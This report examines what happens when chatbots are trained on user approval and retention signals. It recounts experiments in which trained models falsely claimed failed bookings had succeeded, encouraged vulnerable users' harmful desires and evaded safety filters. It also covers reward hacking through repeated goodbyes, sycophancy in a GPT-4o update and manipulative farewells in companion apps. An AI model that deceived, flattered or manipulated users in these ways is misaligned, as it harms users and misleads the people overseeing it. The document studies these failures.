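Most of the methods in earlier sections give little weight to such slow effects, but training on retention gives them much more. Training on short conversations can also reward harmful behaviour, as experiments with simulated users have shown.

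### Training on simulated approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that already had safety training, in four settings where they expected user approval to reward bad behaviour (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025).

| Setting | Situation | What the trained model did |
|---|---|---|
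| Therapy talk | A user wants support for a harmful desire, such as drinking or theft | Encouraged it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see this | Claimed to have made the booking, or steered the user away from booking |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Left out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | A user reveals a political opinion while asking a question | Agreed strongly, however extreme the opinion |

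Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations, with the user's background and first message where relevant. A second language model played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. This second model was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, except in action advice, where the researchers used GPT-4o-mini because Llama did not play the user realistically enough.

The researchers imitated thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons by treating the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as positive examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones. They trained the chatbot on these examples with KTO, collected conversations with the new version, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising. The conversations had only one or two turns.

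The original model behaved well except in some replies in action advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wondered about taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her on how to handle the inventory so that nobody would notice. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

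These results involve more than one mechanism. In therapy talk and the political questions, the chatbot exploited people's tendency to approve of agreement as well as good advice. In booking assistance, it exploited what users could not see. Action advice was the only case where it clearly gained by changing what the user did, because users who took the harmful step had a good experience and rated later replies more highly. Williams and colleagues call all of this *feedback gaming*, to distinguish it from deeper and more lasting changes to what a person wants.

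### Singling out vulnerable users

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. This is plausible for a failed booking, because no user could see that it had failed, but many people who tell a therapist about an addiction want honest advice. The researchers therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy conversations. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement of their harmful desires, while the others rewarded good advice. The chatbot could see a short profile of each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

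Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them. It encouraged their harmful desires and behaved appropriately with almost everyone else. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

The training method may help explain why so few users were enough. The published algorithm ranks all conversations together and keeps the top 6.25% as positive examples. If gameable users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could supply up to 32% of those examples. A real product could have a similar problem if its most dependent users also praise it or use it most.

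In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, with no mention of gullibility. The model learned to encourage harmful desires in users who liked red but not in those who liked blue. It learned this faster than it had with the original profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first.

In another test, the opening messages were identical and the model had to work out each user's type from the conversation. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users. A chatbot that is unsure who is vulnerable may therefore also harm people who never rewarded the behaviour.

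Standard safety tests mostly missed these changes, which is unsurprising because they don't include the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. Scores on tests of toxic language and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) often barely moved, even when all users were gameable. When 2% of users in therapy talk were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

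### Safety training and filtering

Williams and his co-authors tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the harm. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. This had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might believe the remedy had worked.

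The second approach was to have a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, look for harmful conversations and remove them before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a longer set of principles and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they kept the rejected conversations and used them as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

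In booking assistance, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming to have made bookings. The chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in that weather. This is arguably worse than a false claim, since a traveller will eventually discover that a ticket doesn't exist but may never realise that the chatbot had a reason to discourage the trip.

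For therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the openly harmful conversations, yet the trained model still behaved harmfully because it had learned from borderline cases that the judge let through. Filtering replies individually can leave a consistent tendency in the data, because each example looks acceptable by itself.

The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied. The model nearly always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, and sometimes misread the user's situation to do so. Such explanations may not reflect how the model produced its reply, but a developer looking for signs of bad intent in them would often find apparent concern for the user instead.

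### What simulated users can show

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce models that exploit a weakness in user feedback, but not how common that weakness is. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward harmful replies, and they made the booking tool fail every time. They acknowledge that the action-advice setting is unrealistic, since smoking or gambling doesn't usually lead to a good experience that improves the ratings of later replies.

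The finding about 2% of users weakens this objection, because only a small minority needs to behave like the simulated users. But the simulated minority was unusually consistent. Real vulnerable people would respond to encouragement in different ways, some would complain later, and most would give no rating, so a model would have a weaker pattern to learn from.

Exploitation may also be easier when the chatbot and the simulated user are similar language models, if both respond to the same phrases. But real users can talk to a chatbot for much longer than two turns. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns and found no significant increase in harm, but they attribute this to unstable training. Better methods for long conversations could change that result.

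An experiment on real people would be more convincing, but training a chatbot to exploit their addictions would be unethical. Researchers could instead test milder behaviour, such as unnecessary agreement, and follow users to see whether they regretted the advice.

### The users who leave

People who leave a product stop producing signals, so an average can rise because unhappy users quit. Suppose a chatbot has 100 users, each with one conversation a day. Eighty of them send 5 messages and twenty send 30, so the average is 10. An update then annoys the lighter users, and half of them leave. The remaining 60 people behave as before, but the average conversation is now 13.3 messages long, an increase of a third.

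Developers usually measure the average signal among users who stayed. This average can rise when users with low signals leave, even if the signal rises for no individual user. Turns per session, the measure used for XiaoIce, has this weakness.

The next round of training will favour heavy users even more, because they supplied 60% of messages before the update and supply 75% after it. If the chatbot then drives away more of the lighter users, the log will again contain less evidence of the problem.

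Kleinberg and his co-authors suggest looking at the number of users as well as session length. Randomly assigning new users to two versions and counting everyone who started, as Chai did for its retention figures, also ensures that the average includes users who leave.

### Explicit ratings have similar faults

Much of this evidence comes from explicit feedback rather than implicit signals. The gold models in the overoptimisation experiments compared pairs of replies, as annotators do, and Williams's simulated users pressed the equivalent of a thumbs-up button. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and co-authors in which training on ratings led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. A defender of implicit signals could reasonably object that the problem is optimising any imperfect judgement.

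Asking people what they want also has side effects. Milli and her co-authors re-ranked each participant's tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but the drop in hostility came mainly from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger pool might have given a better result.

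Training on any learned reward can select for the reward's errors, and a chatbot can influence users who rate its replies as well as those who merely react to them. Both kinds of data also go missing when users leave. Paid annotators, by contrast, will keep rating a chatbot they dislike. The chatbot also usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can't learn to target that person's weaknesses.

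The clearest difference between ratings and reactions is that reactions are more ambiguous. Users may give flattery an undeserved thumbs-up, but they will rarely give one to an insult. Message length, continued conversation and time spent can all rise when the user is angry, confused or unable to stop. Sentiment is less ambiguous than these measures, though it still rewards a chatbot for eliciting politeness. A user who regrets spending two hours with a chatbot can give it a low rating, but a developer maximising time spent would still count those two hours as a success.

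## What happened when products followed user approval and return visits

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI has published two accounts of what went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

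In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail three days later. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations.

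Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose, for example, that the main reward scores a frank answer 0.4 points higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.2 points higher. The frank answer still wins. If another change cuts the frank answer's lead on the main reward to 0.1, it also wins without the thumbs reward. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.1.

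Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the responses of a small number of users who got the new version with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its launch evaluations measured it. The company released the update because the test users had liked it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

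The A/B tests were a weak check because they relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the training. Asking users to compare two answers side by side doesn't solve this if people prefer the flattering one.

OpenAI monitored the model for two days after the release. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. User feedback was part of the evidence that persuaded OpenAI to restore it, so users' reactions helped to reveal the problem as well as to cause it. OpenAI doesn't explain why the wider public objected to a model that the test users had liked.

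The company said it would now treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to evaluate models for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight and let interested users try models early. In its first account, it had promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback, but it didn't say how it would measure this.

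Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are explicit feedback, so this case is not direct evidence about training on implicit signals. OpenAI doesn't say that it trained the model on the length or sentiment of users' messages, or on whether users came back. It also hasn't published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

Implicit signals played a part in the decision to release the model, because the A/B tests also measured what OpenAI calls "usage patterns". The company doesn't say which patterns it measured or how they changed. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that test users had been more likely to return daily to the winning version. If so, return visits counted in favour of a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

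OpenAI also said that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that models mirrored users' views more, but only when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation. A chatbot that remembers its users has more opportunity to infer their views.

### A/B tests as a form of training

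The researcher Daniel Paleka pointed to OpenAI's remark that test users had liked the model. He argues that A/B testing can optimise a chatbot for retention even if no reward in its training mentions retention. Companies change their chatbots often, and a change meant to fix one behaviour usually affects others. If a company tests each change on some of its users and keeps only those that improve retention, the changes it keeps will tend to be ones that bring people back, for whatever reason.

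Suppose a company tests 50 updates to its chatbot. Each has a random effect on how useful the chatbot is and a separate random effect on how hard it is to leave, both with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Retention depends on the sum of the two, and the company keeps every update that raises it, which will be about 25. On average, each of these makes the chatbot 0.56 points more useful and 0.56 points harder to leave, so each total rises by about 14. Releasing all 50 would leave both totals unchanged on average, so the rise comes from choosing updates by retention, even if nobody intended to make the chatbot harder to leave.

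Paleka compares A/B testing to reinforcement learning with a reward of either 0 or 1. The comparison is useful, but as he notes, A/B testing optimises far more weakly, because a test only accepts or rejects a whole version, while training can adjust a model after every batch of replies. He also doubted that such tests had played a major part in shaping chatbots so far.

His claim that companies mainly watch retention and engagement in these tests is also an inference, based largely on how software companies usually work. He notes that OpenAI uses hourly retention to look for faults in Codex, its coding assistant. This makes sense because programmers will leave a tool that has stopped working, but it doesn't show how OpenAI chooses between versions of ChatGPT.

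The effect could become stronger if developers can predict a test's result without running it, because they could then screen hundreds of candidate models and send only the most promising ones to users. Researchers at Meta have built such a predictor.

### Meta's Love reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to receive more of these hearts. Hearts are explicit ratings in the sense used here, because users add them on purpose, although Han, Chen and colleagues call them implicit signals. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart.

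The researchers collected a million examples and labelled each chatbot message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it hadn't. They included extra messages with hearts so that these made up 10% of the data. They trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters to predict the label from up to ten earlier turns, the user's latest message and the reply.

To check the reward model, Han and colleagues compared its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot with the changes in hearts those versions had produced in live tests, and found a correlation of 0.95. They therefore suggest using it to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. However, none of the ten versions had been optimised directly for hearts, and the reward model may predict them less reliably once a developer starts training chatbots to score well on it.

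Next, the researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on separate rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts differed between versions. In each round, the model wrote four replies to a prompt and learned from the one that scored highest, with a KL penalty. The researchers then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million messages.

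| Model | Weight on hearts | Hearts in live test | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000, which is much too large a difference to be due to chance. The moderate model's increase is less certain, with a published 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 19%. That interval was calculated as if every message were independent, but one person may send many messages, and some people use hearts far more than others. The true interval is therefore probably wider, and the moderate model may have had no effect.

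The detailed results don't support the claim in Han and colleagues' introduction that the model maintained helpfulness and safety while achieving the increase of up to 28%. The aggressive model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and both trained models also scored worse for safety. The helpfulness score comes from another reward model, so it is itself a proxy, but the researchers chose it.

The reward model for hearts also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Removing these cases from the training data helped only slightly, so the researchers kept them and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

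The most obvious fault was that the aggressive model kept saying goodbye. In one conversation, the user typed gibberish several times and the model answered each message with a farewell. Training rewarded farewells because people often attach a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Han and colleagues call this *reward hacking*, meaning that the model earns the reward through a superficial feature instead of a better answer.

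The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts, though. The aggressive model said "bye" in about 21,000 more messages per million than the baseline. If each of those messages was still twice as likely as average to get a heart, together they would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the rest probably came from a change in tone, because the replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks without getting longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

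Both trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Training on hearts therefore encouraged the chatbot to end conversations, while training on continuation, as Chai did, rewards it for prolonging them, even though both signals seem to measure whether users like the chatbot.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But that rise is a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The aggressive model raised the rate by 0.028 percentage points, which by the same relationship would raise the odds by about 0.02%. This estimate assumes that hearts cause people to stay, but friendly or enthusiastic users may do more of both. The researchers don't report whether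 retention changed in the live test.

### Experiments on agreement and goodbyes

The Meta test measured users' approval but not whether they were better off. Myra Cheng and colleagues measured both in a 2025 study of sycophancy, which included two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't.

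People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who judged chatbots by either approval or return visits would therefore have favoured the sycophantic one.

Because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, these differences are good evidence of cause and effect. But they concern what people said they would do, and the researchers couldn't check who had been at fault. Standing firm is sometimes the better choice, but the chatbot was given only one side of each conflict, which didn't justify making people so confident.

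In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 replies from six popular companion apps to users' goodbye messages. They found emotional manipulation in roughly two-fifths of the replies, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something the user would miss. One app, designed to support mental wellbeing, did not do this.

The researchers then tested these tactics in controlled chats with American adults. By some measures, people engaged up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye as when the chatbot let them go. They stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. A continuation label like Chai's would still count replies that used these tactics as successes.

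The same tactics also made people more likely to say they would give up the app. Training for long-term retention might therefore discourage some of the behaviour that training for conversation length encourages. This fits Chai's finding that the two measures favoured different reward models. The experiments don't show how the apps came to behave this way. The companies may have trained for longer conversations, but a chatbot could also learn clingy farewells from romantic fiction or from the characters users create.

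### Heavy use and loneliness

Evidence about the effects of heavy chatbot use is harder to interpret. In 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a four-week trial with 981 participants. The researchers randomly assigned them to use ChatGPT by text or by one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This held for both text and voice and for every type of conversation. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so loneliness may lead people to talk to a chatbot more, heavy use may make them lonelier, or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both.

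In the randomised part of the trial, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned to open-ended ones, but also tended to be less dependent on the chatbot. Measuring only loneliness or only dependence would have missed one of these effects.

Whatever its cause, the correlation means that the people who supply the most data for training are on average lonelier than other users.

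Families who have sued OpenAI make a stronger claim, alleging that it designed ChatGPT in ways that made users psychologically dependent. OpenAI denies responsibility for the harm they describe. A lawsuit may bring out internal documents about how a company chose its rewards, but an allegation is not evidence that the company designed its product this way, or of how many users were affected.

### How users rate disempowering conversations

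In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in ordinary conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. They call a conversation *disempowering* if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, they mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, which is whether a conversation could have such an effect.

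Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations on a four-level scale from none to severe. The researchers found that over 95% of its grades were within one level of a human reader's. This is a lenient test, because a grade of moderate would pass even if the human reader had chosen mild or severe.

Anthropic estimates that about one in 1,300 of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs. In the worst cases, Claude emphatically agreed with users who believed they were being watched or had a divine mission. The rate was about one in 2,100 for distorting value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorting actions. The cases involving actions included users who repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a partner and sent its answers word for word. These rates are low, but at a hundred million conversations a day, one in 1,300 would be about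 76,000 conversations daily.

Sharma and colleagues analysed over 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. The pattern was similar across topics.

The ratings changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their values, or adopted a judgement that wasn't theirs, were rated much lower than average. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated the conversation favourably. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy has no reason to mark the chatbot down, unlike someone who regrets sending a message.

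The lower ratings after regretted actions partly result from the method, because regret was one of the signs Sharma and colleagues looked for. The main finding may have a similar problem, since the grading scale treats users deferring to Claude's judgement as a warning sign, and people who defer to an assistant probably like it more to begin with. The researchers also couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful answer.

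Anthropic also notes that unusually good or bad conversations are probably overrepresented among those rated. The study therefore shows a correlation between approval and risky conversations, but not that users approved because of the risky behaviour or that training on their approval would increase it.

Another experiment in the paper tested part of that last step. The researchers had Claude write 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers chose among them. Choosing from more candidates hardly changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering.

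The reward model didn't make the problem worse, which is mildly reassuring, because one that simply followed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have been expected to. But it didn't reduce the problem either, even though it was designed partly to promote harmlessness. The prompts were artificial, and the model that graded the replies sometimes gave different grades to replies with no obvious difference.

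Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations during the year, particularly after May 2025. The increase began around the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause.

### What companies say and what outsiders can check

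OpenAI says it doesn't try to maximise the time people spend in ChatGPT. In August 2025 it wrote that it cares more about whether people do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. In the same post it said it also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning suggests the product is useful. The two statements are compatible, but a company that doesn't reward long sessions can still favour a chatbot that people find hard to give up.

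Han and colleagues say that hearts are only a practical stand-in for satisfaction, and they want to extend their method to retention, engagement and trust. Chai has gone furthest, naming screen time and revenue as goals of its research. Anthropic says the gap between how users see a conversation at the time and how they experience it afterwards is a core part of the problem. These statements are evidence of what the companies want to be judged by, but they don't reveal how the companies weight each reward or which measures they use to choose a version for release.

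Outsiders can test a public chatbot for flattery, as Cheng's team did, or say goodbye to it and record the reply. Such tests can miss behaviour that depends on the user's history. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 800 users ask questions through their own ChatGPT and Gemini accounts, and found that standard tests did not capture how the personalised chatbots behaved. Sharma and colleagues have published their grading instructions, so another company could repeat the study on its own conversations, but people outside Anthropic can't check the conversations used in the original study.

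The most informative test is to compare versions of a model trained on different rewards by asking each version's users how they are doing. Only a company can run this test, and Chai could have done so. Outside researchers can run smaller trials with volunteers, but they can't train ChatGPT on a different reward.

### Rules on companion chatbots

The first US state laws on companion chatbots deal mainly with disclosure and suicide. New York's, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users at the start of an interaction that they aren't talking to a human, and remind them at least every three hours if it continues.

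California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. An operator must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must publish its protocol for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. Neither law forbids companies from training on retention or time spent.

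The European Union's AI Act could apply more directly to some design choices. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It similarly bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. An app that tries to make users feel guilty for leaving would break these rules only if it also impaired their decision-making and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

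China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. It also required them to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and barred companion services from obstructing users who wanted to leave. The final rules may differ in some details.
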